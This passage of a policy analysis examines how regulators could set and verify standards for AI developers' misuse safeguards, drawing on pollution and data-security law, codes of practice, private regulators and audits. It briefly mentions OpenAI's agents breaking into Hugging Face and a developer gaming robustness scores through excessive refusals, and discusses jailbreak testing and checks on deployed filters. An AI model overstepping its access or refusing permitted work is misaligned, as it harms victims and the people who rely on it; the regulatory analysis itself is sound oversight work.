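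This method would reverse the result Alder and Birch get under California's SB 53. Birch's staff broke its safeguards in five hours, and management released the model unchanged, so Birch is in much the same position as Wyndham after the second hack. Alder paid for 250 hours of outside testing and fixed the fault the testers found. Alder would have to explain why it skipped the second round, but it could show that it had taken the risk seriously.

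The burden of proof would matter most in the cases between these two, where qualified experts disagree. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company wins in the hearing that the Eleventh Circuit imagined, because the FTC has to prove the violation. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead puts the burden on an organisation facing a claim for compensation. The EU's AI rules combine the two approaches, since a provider has to justify its release decision to the AI Office, but the Commission has to establish intention or negligence before it can fine the provider.

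A developer should at least have to prove that it took the basic measures, because it has the test records and usage logs. Making it prove that its safeguards were adequate in every respect would be harsher, since nobody has settled what "adequate" means. A fair compromise would require the developer to prove that it took every measure on a published list, and the regulator to prove any claim that a competent developer would have done more.

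### What data regulators had that AI regulators don't

Such a list would be short at first, because there is no mature catalogue of misuse safeguards and the methods still change quickly. When the FTC sued Wyndham, by contrast, firewalls and encryption were ordinary products, and engineers knew roughly what each could do.

Decided cases will also be rare. The FTC drew its roughly 50 cases from the whole American economy. If ten companies make the most capable models, it would have to bring five cases against each to build a similar record. Courts are even slower. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a journal note, calls the Bulgarian case the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements. That judgment came more than five years after the GDPR took effect. Regulators could build a record faster by publishing anonymised findings from their private talks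 with developers.

Harm from AI misuse can also be harder to notice early and to undo than harm from a data breach. Wyndham learned of the second attack when customers complained about fraudulent charges, and a bank can cancel a card and refund at least some of the money. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, the victims may have no connection to the developer, and the safeguard's failure may go unnoticed until people have died. Data regulators could learn from hundreds of hacks which safeguards to treat as basic, but it would be unacceptable to wait for several biological attacks before writing a similar list for AI.

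An AI regulator would therefore have to learn from jailbreaks that hurt nobody. Article 32 is a better model than the FTC's ban on unfair practices, because a European regulator can act on poor security before it causes any harm. The FTC has to show actual or likely injury. The judge who first heard the LabMD case dismissed it because he thought the agency had shown neither, though the commissioners later overruled him.

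The regulator also needs to know about the jailbreaks. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the California and New York laws, a developer that receives the student's report can fix the fault without telling the state.

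## Can a duty to match the state of the art raise standards over time?

A duty to match the state of the art can raise standards if a regulator finds out what the best firms achieve, publishes a level and sets a date for the others to reach it. European and American pollution laws require all three. The EU's Code requires state-of-the-art methods for much of a developer's work, but it doesn't require anyone to collect the results or publish a level, so a developer can't easily tell how far it is behind the best.

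### New limits for old factories

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), the consolidated text of the Industrial Emissions Directive, covers power stations, waste incinerators and many other polluting plants. The European Commission organises an exchange of data among member states, industry, campaign groups and the EU's chemicals agency. It then publishes conclusions on the "best available techniques" for each industry, with the range of emissions that plants achieve using them. Within four years of publication, the authorities must review the plants' permits and make sure the plants comply.

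A technique counts as available if firms in the industry could use it at a viable cost, even if no plant in the EU has it yet. The best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cement works with a good dust filter emit between 5 and 10 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas. The permit sets a limit based on that range but doesn't prescribe the filter, so a cement works may meet the limit in some other way.

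The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) revised these rules and criticised the practice of setting limits at the laxest end of the range, which is 10 milligrams in this example. Authorities must now set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve, and the operator has to analyse whether the plant could meet 5 milligrams. An authority can set a limit above 10 only if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting that limit disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It must reassess the exception at least every four years.

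The system is slow. The data exchange for one industry can last four years, and plants can then take another four to comply. The stricter rule on permits may not apply to some existing plants until 2036.

### The American minimum

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to mandate the greatest reduction in hazardous air pollutants that it considers achievable, taking cost into account. But the limit can't be laxer than a minimum that the EPA calculates from what plants already achieve.

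For a new plant, the minimum is the performance of the best-controlled similar plant. For existing plants, it is the average performance of the best 12% of those for which the EPA has data, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. Existing plants normally get up to three years to comply. The EPA must review its standards at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary".

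The act also lets the EPA prescribe equipment or working practices for pollution that nobody can practicably measure, but the agency has to use a numerical limit whenever one is feasible. An AI regulator could similarly start by prescribing how developers test their safeguards and later add a target measured in hours.

The law also provides for delays by the agency. If the EPA is 18 months late with a standard, each major plant in the category must apply for its own permit, with limits equivalent to those the missing standard would have set.

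### Five developers, from 2 to 40 hours

Suppose five developers have similar models, and one laboratory runs the same test on each model's safeguards. Experts need 2, 5, 8, 20 and 40 hours to get past them. Assume for now that the laboratory can measure these times reliably.

| Minimum set by | Hours required | Developers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The middle developer | 8 | 2 of 5 |
| The average of all five | 15 | 3 of 5 |
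| The second-best developer | 20 | 3 of 5 |
| The average of the best two | 30 | 4 of 5 |
| The best developer | 40 | 4 of 5 |

The American rule for existing plants gives 15 hours. There are only five developers, so averaging the best five means averaging all of them, even though the formula is meant to pull an industry towards its leaders. The 12% formula would not help, because 12% of five developers is less than one developer.

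Applying the American rule for new plants would set a 40-hour standard, which only the leader meets. A factory may run for decades, but developers replace their models every few months. If each new model counted as a new plant, most of the market would soon face the 40-hour standard.

The European method starts by identifying the best available techniques. Suppose experts choose the kind of filter that the 20-hour and 40-hour developers both use. The published range would then be 20 to 40 hours. Every developer would have to reach 20 hours under the practice that lawmakers criticised, while the 2024 revision would require each to aim for 40 and justify anything less. The three weaker developers would also learn what kind of filter to build.

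With so few firms, one company can change the standard a lot. If the leader withdraws its model, the average falls from 15 hours to 8.75, even though no developer's safeguards have become weaker. If the leader improves from 40 hours to 100, the average rises to 27, and the 20-hour developer no longer meets the standard, even though its safeguards haven't changed. In a category of 500 factories, the best 12% would be 60 factories, so a change at any one of them would have little effect on the average.

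The regulator also has to decide whether to average across developers or models. If the 2-hour developer releases three more models that are just as weak, the average across all models drops to about 10 hours.

The second-best developer's result is probably the best minimum for a group this small. Two companies have already reached 20 hours, so the minimum doesn't depend on one company's secret method, and it wouldn't change if the leader improved further. It would still fall to 8 if the leader left the market, so the law should prevent the minimum from dropping just because a company leaves.

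Any of these rules would also have to count wrongful refusals, or the leader might reach 40 hours by refusing half of all biology questions. European permits similarly must consider other environmental effects, so that a plant doesn't clean its smoke by polluting a river.

### How fast the minimum rises

An average can keep rising even if the leader doesn't improve. Suppose the three failing developers improve to exactly 15 hours. The average, and so the new minimum, rises to 21, and the 20-hour developer fails the next review. If everyone below the minimum improves only enough to meet it, the next two averages are 24.8 and about 27.8 hours. Each of these two increases closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the leader's 40 hours.

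Getting from 15 hours to about 28 would take three reviews, which means 24 years if reviews happen every eight years and three years if they happen yearly. The Clean Air Act requires a review but doesn't expressly require the EPA to recalculate the average each time, so a drafter who wants standards to rise this way should write the recalculation into the law.

Yearly reviews would suit safeguards better than the timetable for factories. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that safeguards can improve a lot in six months. A developer can also change a filter much faster than a factory can rebuild a chimney, so a few months would often be enough to comply.

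### The phrase in the EU's Code

Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's first recital that appropriate measures will often require signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art". A provider can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, so a model that plainly can't help with weapons doesn't need the best filter in the industry.

The same phrase appears in several of the Code's binding measures. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art safety framework and assess at least every 12 months whether it is still adequate. Their model evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimates and safeguard tests must all use methods that are at least state of the art. But Measure 5.1, the rule on the safeguards themselves, requires only that they be appropriate and "sufficiently robust". The AI Office can use the recital to interpret that measure, but the word "often"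 leaves room for argument.

The duty to use up-to-date tests could still raise the standard for safeguards indirectly. Suppose a filter withstands last year's attack methods for 40 hours but this year's for only 15. When the provider assesses the risk of its next model, it has to use the newer methods and base its case for release on the worse result.

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". This definition is stricter than the European pollution standard because it doesn't mention cost or whether other firms can get the technique. Read literally, the forefront in the example is 40 hours. But if the leader keeps its method secret, the other four can't adopt it, and the AI Office could hardly expect them to know what it is.

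The provider makes the first judgment about what counts as state of the art, using its own results and whatever its rivals have published. The AI Office can disagree, and it is better placed to judge because it sees every signatory's Model Report.

Outside researchers can add some data. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access for monitoring after release, except for models that are similarly safe to earlier ones. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

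The AI Office could turn "state of the art" into a usable standard without setting a pass mark in law. Each year it could collect results from a common test, publish the range without naming companies, and set a deadline for providers below a certain level to improve or explain why their remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, the published range would be 2 to 40 hours, and the 5-hour developer would find it hard to call its safeguards state of the art.

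### Would the leaders hold back?

Under a best-developer rule, a leader whose new filter improves its robustness from 40 hours to 60 also raises its own legal minimum to 60. It can't return to 40 if the filter turns out to be expensive or annoys customers. It might therefore choose not to deploy the filter, or avoid tests that would show how good it is.

A rule based on the average or second-best result mostly removes this problem. If the leader improves to 60 hours, the average rises only to 19 and the second-best result stays at 20. The leader might welcome a higher average, because it forces rivals to spend more.

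American law also rewards plants that act early. A plant that cut its hazardous emissions by 90% before the EPA proposed a standard could keep a limit based on that cut for six years after the standard would otherwise have applied. In large categories of plants, the 12% average leaves out those that reached the strictest level only shortly before the standard, so a recent investment doesn't immediately raise the minimum for everyone.

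A safeguard law could similarly give a developer well above the minimum an extra year before a higher minimum applies. During that year, the developer would still have to fix any jailbreak it learned of. Six years would be far too long. With only five developers, leaving a recent leader out of the average would be a mistake because it would cut the minimum to 8.75 hours.

The regulator should take some account of improvements. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7411*, requires the EPA, when it revises a standard, to consider better results that enforcement shows plants are achieving. In the 2024 revision, lawmakers wrote that lax limits discourage frontrunners from using more effective techniques, presumably because competitors can comply with cheaper ones.

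### Frozen methods and helpful details

A published list of best techniques can slow innovation, because a developer who knows that the listed filter will satisfy the regulator may not want to risk anything else. The European system has had this problem even though it prescribes no technique. An official evaluation found the Directive "not dynamic enough" and too weak in its support for new processes.

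The 2024 revision addresses this by setting up a centre that studies new techniques and feeds its findings into the published documents. Authorities can also exempt a plant from some requirements for up to 30 months while it tests a new technique. A similar exemption for weapons safeguards would be dangerous, but a developer could run a new filter alongside the old one until tests show that the new one works.

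The Code deals with the problem by allowing alternatives. Samwald and colleagues write that demonstrating equal or better safety by more efficient means should count as advancing the state of the art, as should targeted methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. The Clean Air Act similarly requires the EPA to accept an alternative to a prescribed practice if the operator shows that it cuts emissions at least as much. These rules reward better methods only if a common test can show that two safeguards are equally good, because without one a provider could call almost any cheaper filter equivalent.

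Attackers could also learn a lot from a published document on how the best AI filter works and where it fails, a risk that doesn't arise with a factory's dust filter. If all five developers then install the same AI filter, one jailbreak might work on all five models.

Much of the useful information is less sensitive. A regulator can publish the range of results and the general type of safeguard while keeping the test questions and known weaknesses secret. Anthropic has already published the general design of its filters, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in the company's own tests of the 2026 version.

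The Industrial Emissions Directive has a ready-made system for handling confidential data. Officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see the data, while industry and campaign groups normally get an anonymised version. Anonymity works less well with five developers than with 500 factories, because rivals may guess which developer scored 40 hours. A list of the best techniques should include several kinds of safeguard, so that developers don't all copy one.

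### Smaller developers

The 2-hour developer may be a small company that can't afford the leader's research. The Code lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate. They can put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. These concessions reduce paperwork and testing costs, but they don't expressly permit weaker safeguards.

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA may let small sources of pollution use "generally available" controls instead of requiring the greatest achievable reduction. That makes sense for a small workshop that emits less than a refinery. A small AI company may have fewer users, but its model can give each of them as much help with a weapon as a large company's model could, and attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to break.

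A better way to help small developers is to make good safeguards cheaper. Governments could pay for shared tests, and leading developers could license their filters. The Code already encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, though it doesn't require leading developers to share their filters. If a small company still can't protect a dangerous model, it could offer the model only to vetted customers.

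### When the best is still too weak

A duty to match the state of the art doesn't help much if the best safeguards are weak. If experts could break all five developers' safeguards within ten minutes, a safeguard that lasted ten minutes would satisfy the duty.

Both pollution laws therefore have a second check. Under the European Directive, a plant that uses the best available techniques has to do more if the local air or water would otherwise fall short of EU quality standards. Under section 112, the EPA has to reassess the remaining risk within eight years of setting a standard and tighten it if necessary to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". For substances that may cause cancer, it must set a further standard if the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk isn't below one in a million.

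Nobody can calculate the remaining risk of a biological attack that precisely. But the Code also requires the provider to find the remaining risk acceptable, so even the 40-hour safeguard may not be enough for a very dangerous model.

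## Should following a recognised code count as compliance?

A developer that has followed a recognised code should start with an advantage before a regulator or a court, but the other side should be able to show that the code wasn't enough. For misuse safeguards, the EU and California so far treat following a code or passing an audit only as evidence in the developer's favour. Ohio went further for data security in 2018, and two proposals for licensed private regulators would go further for AI.

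### Four kinds of credit

Suppose a code requires AI developers to commission 100 hours of outside attack testing, fix weaknesses promptly and monitor accounts, and Alder does all three. Three months after release, criminals find a universal jailbreak and use Alder's model to shut down a chain of hospitals, causing $200 million of damage. The consequences for Alder depend on the code's legal effect.

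| Legal effect | Real example | What that effect would mean for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | The EU's Code | The code counts in Alder's favour, but the judge or regulator can still find its safeguards inadequate |
| Rebuttable presumption | The EU's harmonised standards | Alder has complied unless the other side shows otherwise |
| Deemed compliance | California's option to report incidents under federal rules | Alder has complied, even if the code was too weak |
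| Shield from lawsuits | Ohio's 2018 law on data security | The hospitals can't recover their losses by suing Alder for negligence |

Complying with a rule and being safe from lawsuits are separate matters. An American carmaker can meet every federal safety standard and still be sued over a dangerous design. A regulator may also still fine a company that is protected from negligence claims.

### What signing the EU's Code is worth

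The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, rule out treating adherence as "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that Alder had followed every measure and had still broken Article 55.

In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) explains that harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity but the Code does not. Some accounts overstate the Code's effect. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity".

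Signing still has practical benefits. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect the commitments they have carried out. A provider loses these benefits for any chapter it opts out of. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

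A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that satisfies the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with the Code's. For instance, a provider that vetted its customers instead of using a filter could explain why vetting left no more risk. A provider that doesn't sign might also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office would know less about how it works. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

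The Code is meant to be temporary. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that in European product law, legislators set only the essential requirements, and industry experts draft voluntary standards that fill in the detail. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

This could make a large difference to the provider whose safeguards lasted 40 hours. Under the Code, it has to persuade the AI Office that 40 hours is enough for its model. If a harmonised standard required 30 hours for that kind of model, the AI Office would have to presume that the provider had complied unless it found a reason to think otherwise. The presumption would cover only what the standard covers, so a standard on testing filters wouldn't help a provider with poor account monitoring.

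The danger is that the people who draft the standard also decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) calls this a democratic deficit, because governments have left that decision to AI companies and industry-led standards bodies. She doesn't see the same problem in food safety, where people understand the risks well. The AI Act encourages standards bodies to include consumer groups and small firms, but few of them can afford to hire someone who knows how to attack an AI model. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

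### How SB 813 lost its protections

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, originally gave developers much more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions. In an early one, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that a state-approved private body had certified its model at the time. A later version weakened this defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. That presumption was still in the bill in May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), but legislators later removed it.

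The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

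In the hospitals' lawsuit, Alder could show the jury its audit, and the hospitals could call an expert to testify that the standard was too easy. Even without the clause, a judge might well have allowed both under the ordinary rules of evidence, so the clause probably changes little. A developer might still pay for an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but the audit wouldn't protect it much in court.

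This caution makes sense while the underlying duties are so weak. The act defines an audit as a check on the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Birch could pass that audit by keeping its modest promises. If passing had created a presumption of reasonable care, Birch would have gained protection in court by doing ten hours of testing.

BSA, a software industry group, thought even the weaker scheme was premature, partly because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. It is also reasonable to argue for starting early, because good auditors take years to train and approve, and a state that waits until it needs them will have to use whoever is available.

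SB 53's option to report incidents under federal rules has a much stronger effect. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated rules is deemed to comply with the state's reporting duty for as long as it meets them. Failing to meet them violates SB 53.

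Deemed compliance works for incident reporting because it is easy to check whether a developer reported an incident by the deadline, and filing a second, similar report doesn't improve safety. Judging whether a safeguard is strong enough is much harder, and SB 53's federal route doesn't cover that judgment.

### Ohio's data-security defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. The company must prove that it had a written security programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. Whether a programme is suitable depends on the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools.

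When a publisher revises its framework, the law sensibly gives companies a year to comply with the new version or lose the legal defence. A similar law for AI safeguards would need a shorter period, because year-old protections against jailbreaks may be nearly useless.

The defence is narrower than "safe harbour" suggests. It doesn't cover breach-of-contract claims. The company also has to prove in court that it "reasonably" conformed, which could require the same expensive experts as a trial over whether its security was reasonable. The law is voluntary, so not having a programme doesn't by itself make a company liable.

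There seems to be little good evidence on whether Ohio's law has improved security. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws, and Connecticut passed one that protects companies only from punitive damages, but this shows only that legislators liked the idea. Breach counts in Ohio wouldn't show whether the law worked either, because attacks rise and fall for many other reasons. A useful study would compare how many firms adopted a framework in Ohio and in similar states, before and after 2018, and then check whether the adopters had fewer serious breaches. Without checking breaches, the law could look successful even if it only protected companies that already had good security.

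Ohio could at least list frameworks that security engineers had used for years, which an AI legislator can't do yet.

### Private regulators with a licence to lose

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes stronger legal protection in return for closer supervision. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that backed SB 813. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

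Hadfield's proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, would require developers to join a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it is with non-AI tools. The regulators would work out which tests and safeguards achieve it. A developer in good standing with its regulator would be in good standing with the government, so this is a form of deemed compliance.

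Both want regulators to compete, because they expect competition to produce cheaper and better ways of testing AI. Hadfield contrasts this with FINRA, the private body that makes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA has no competitors, and some critics think it has come to resemble a government agency.

Competition among private regulators could also reward leniency. If five developers shared three regulators, a regulator with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left for a less demanding competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly choose among credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

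Under Hadfield's safeguard, a regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes set by the government can lose its licence, and with it all its income. She thinks having several regulators makes the threat of revocation credible, because clients could move to another. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose one that was hiding risks.

Ball also proposes that if a regulator loses its licence for negligence, every developer it certified should lose its protection from lawsuits. A developer that chose a lax regulator would therefore be exposed if another client of that regulator caused a disaster. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use. If one regulator certified three of the five developers, officials might hesitate to remove protection from most of the industry at once. The law would also have to specify whether the developers lost protection for harm that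 had already happened.

Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing that a regulator is lax, which is difficult when disasters are rare. If lax standards led to a disaster in 2% of years, the regulator would still have about an 82% chance of going a decade without one. Hadfield argues that governments can judge outcomes even when they don't know the best way to achieve them. That is true of accident rates for self-driving cars, but much less true of biological weapons, because nobody can measure the remaining risk well enough to know whether a regulator has been good or lucky.

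The government could have its own testers attack the models each regulator had certified, using the same hours, budget and secret questions for every regulator. If the models certified by one regulator kept failing within minutes, officials could act before anyone was hurt. The government would still need skilled testers, but fewer than it would need to supervise every developer closely.

### Who pays when the code wasn't enough?

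Alder followed the code fully, and its safeguards still failed. One answer is that Alder shouldn't pay. The criminals caused the damage, and Alder did everything the experts who wrote the code thought necessary. If a jury can decide afterwards that it should have done more, the company can't know in advance what the law requires, and it has less reason to follow the code.

Ball adds that courts don't hold a phone company responsible when a customer uses the phone to commit fraud. He thinks AI will be a similarly basic technology, with so many uses that no developer could pay for all the harm its customers do. But a phone line doesn't teach the caller how to commit fraud, whereas Alder's model may have supplied the skill the criminals lacked.

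The other answer is that the hospitals shouldn't pay either, because they didn't choose the model, test its safeguards or earn anything from it. Alder is better placed to prevent the next failure, and it can insure against the cost. A code can also be too lax because the whole industry is. In 1928 two American tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

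Protection can encourage some developers to adopt the code while stopping others from improving on it. Suppose an attack like this would do $200 million of damage, and victims who sue have an even chance of making the developer pay. The other numbers are also invented:

- With Birch's current safeguards, there is a 5% chance of such an attack each year.
- Following the code costs $3 million a year and cuts the chance to 3%.
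- A second round of outside testing, which the code doesn't require, costs another $300,000 and cuts it to 2%.

Alder faces the same costs but already follows the code because its customers insist on it.

Without any protection, Birch expects to pay victims an average of $5 million a year. The code and the second round of testing would cut this to $2 million but cost $3.3 million, so Birch does neither. Alder pays for the second round because it saves $1 million in expected damages.

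With a full shield, Birch adopts the code, since $3 million of work saves it $5 million. But neither company pays for the second round, because neither has any damages left to avoid.

Suppose a rebuttable presumption cuts the victims' chance of winning from one in two to one in five when the developer has followed the code. Birch adopts the code. Both companies pay for the second round because it still saves each of them $400,000.

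| Effect of following the code | Expected damage from Birch's model | From Alder's model | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Full shield | $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the second round cost $500,000, neither company would pay for it under the presumption, which would then do no better than the shield. If there were three developers like Alder for every one like Birch, the shield would lead to more damage than no protection at all. A shield is also a weak incentive if victims can rarely trace an attack to a particular model, because developers would seldom lose a lawsuit even without it.

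A presumption is still the better choice when nobody knows how good the code is. It rewards Birch for adopting the code and leaves Alder some reason to do more. The presumption should end when the code goes out of date, and it shouldn't protect a developer that knew of a serious jailbreak and didn't fix it. It also shouldn't stop a regulator from ordering repairs, because Alder's good record doesn't protect future victims.

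Ball suggests weaker versions of his shield. It could apply in full only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage, and above that weaken to a presumption or no longer apply. Alder would then have full protection in the hospital case but not after an attack ten times as large. Ball also accepts that a presumption could replace the shield altogether, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

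Under a presumption, the hospitals would probably lose if the jailbreak was new and Alder had no warning of it. Lawmakers could compensate them without deciding who was at fault. The United States does this for people injured by vaccines, through a programme funded by a tax on each dose. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of that programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases, where lawyers and administration take much of the rest. He uses these figures to criticise lawsuits rather than to propose a fund for AI, but they are a good argument for one. A government that takes away the hospitals' right to sue could require developers to pay into a fund in return.

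## How can a regulator check what a developer says about its safeguards?

A regulator can check a test result by attacking the system that customers use, and it can check a process by comparing the developer's records with the decisions that followed. EU law lets the Commission demand the access it needs for both. In the United States, the most thorough checks are voluntary, and as of December 2026 developers choose who does them.

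### Is the tested system the one on sale?

Suppose a developer reports that five outside teams attacked its safeguards against biological misuse for 100 hours each and only one got through. Before relying on this result, a regulator needs to know that the teams were skilled and really had 100 hours, that they attacked the system now on sale, and that later updates haven't weakened the safeguards.

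Customers use a combination of a model, a filter, a threshold at which the filter blocks a request, and account monitoring. Testers may get a different version of any of these. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards to find out what the model can do. A regulator that mistook one of these for a safeguard test would underestimate the safeguards. It would overestimate them if the testers had attacked a stricter filter than customers get.

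The version that outsiders test can also differ from the one the developer releases, because developers keep adjusting safeguards until the last days before release. Testers therefore need the final version, but they may never get to verify it, as with GPT-5.5. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

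Two inexpensive checks would help show whether customers get the safeguards that were tested. The developer could record a hash of the model and filter files at the time of the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. If the hashes still match six months later, the files haven't changed. But matching hashes don't prove that the company's servers run those files, so the regulator could also buy ordinary accounts and replay some of the testers' requests. If the filter blocked 190 of 200 requests in the test but only 120 of the same requests from an ordinary account, customers are using a weaker safeguard than the one tested.

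Updates need a separate rule. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it "may" repeat attack tests periodically, or after changes to its infrastructure or code, so the choice remains with the company. A regulator could require developers to rerun earlier attacks after every change to the safeguards and to run new ones after a large change.

### Did the process change anything?

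Under a process rule, the regulator has to find out whether the company did what its documents describe, and whether that work affected any decision. Suppose Birch, the invented developer with the weak promises, has a risk assessment on file for a model it released on 10 March. The file's edit history shows that someone wrote the assessment on 9 March, but in February Birch had already invited journalists to the launch. The assessment may be accurate, but it probably didn't influence the decision to release the model.

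A regulator could also look at a developer's record over several releases. If testing never led the developer to delay, restrict or change any of its last ten models, the regulator could fairly ask what result would have stopped a launch and who could have stopped it, even though the safeguards may have been excellent every time.

The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities under the Code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. Officials can start by asking each of the people responsible the same questions. If the person in charge of assurance objected to a release in writing and nobody answered, the provider documented the process but mostly didn't follow it.

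### Reports and records

The easiest check is to read what developers publish, which anyone can do. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) examined OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and found judgment calls that looked like technical method. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious because it risks overstating what the model can do, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make the same model look less dangerous.

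Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgments, and to require every provider to explain its choice at each one. This would make reports easier to compare without dictating the choices. But even with such a list, a report can't reveal a bad result that the company left out.

To check a developer's report, a regulator needs the records behind it, such as test logs, messages about faults and minutes of the release meeting. The European Commission can demand information, and by late August 2026 it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies. In California, developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents, which the Attorney General could seek in an investigation.

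Records made at the time are harder to fake than a summary written afterwards, because many people and computer systems leave traces of the same event. If a developer reports testing its safeguards with 100 hours of attacks, the regulator can check whether the log shows 100 hours or 60. But some decisions may never be written down, and a company that expects inspections may settle awkward questions by phone.

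### Asking the staff

Interviews can fill some of those gaps. An engineer may know that a test passed only after a manager lowered the threshold, or that the team stopped looking for jailbreaks once the launch date was set. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

Officials can only interview people they know to ask, so they also depend on staff who come forward. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, the AI Office has an anonymous channel for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models. These people can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also file a complaint under its own name.

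The student who found the universal jailbreak would have trouble using either route. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, and the student neither works for the developer nor sells a product built on its model. A simple form for reporting jailbreaks would fix this and give the Office a source of evidence that developers don't control.

Coming forward can be risky for employees. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

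A whistleblower can be mistaken or have a grudge, so a regulator should treat a tip as a reason to request particular records. Staff also can't report a weakness that none of them has noticed.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can combine documents, interviews and tests, and spend longer on one company than most officials could. How much it finds depends on the time and access it gets. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from two nonprofits investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

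Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to work with an external auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee that receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

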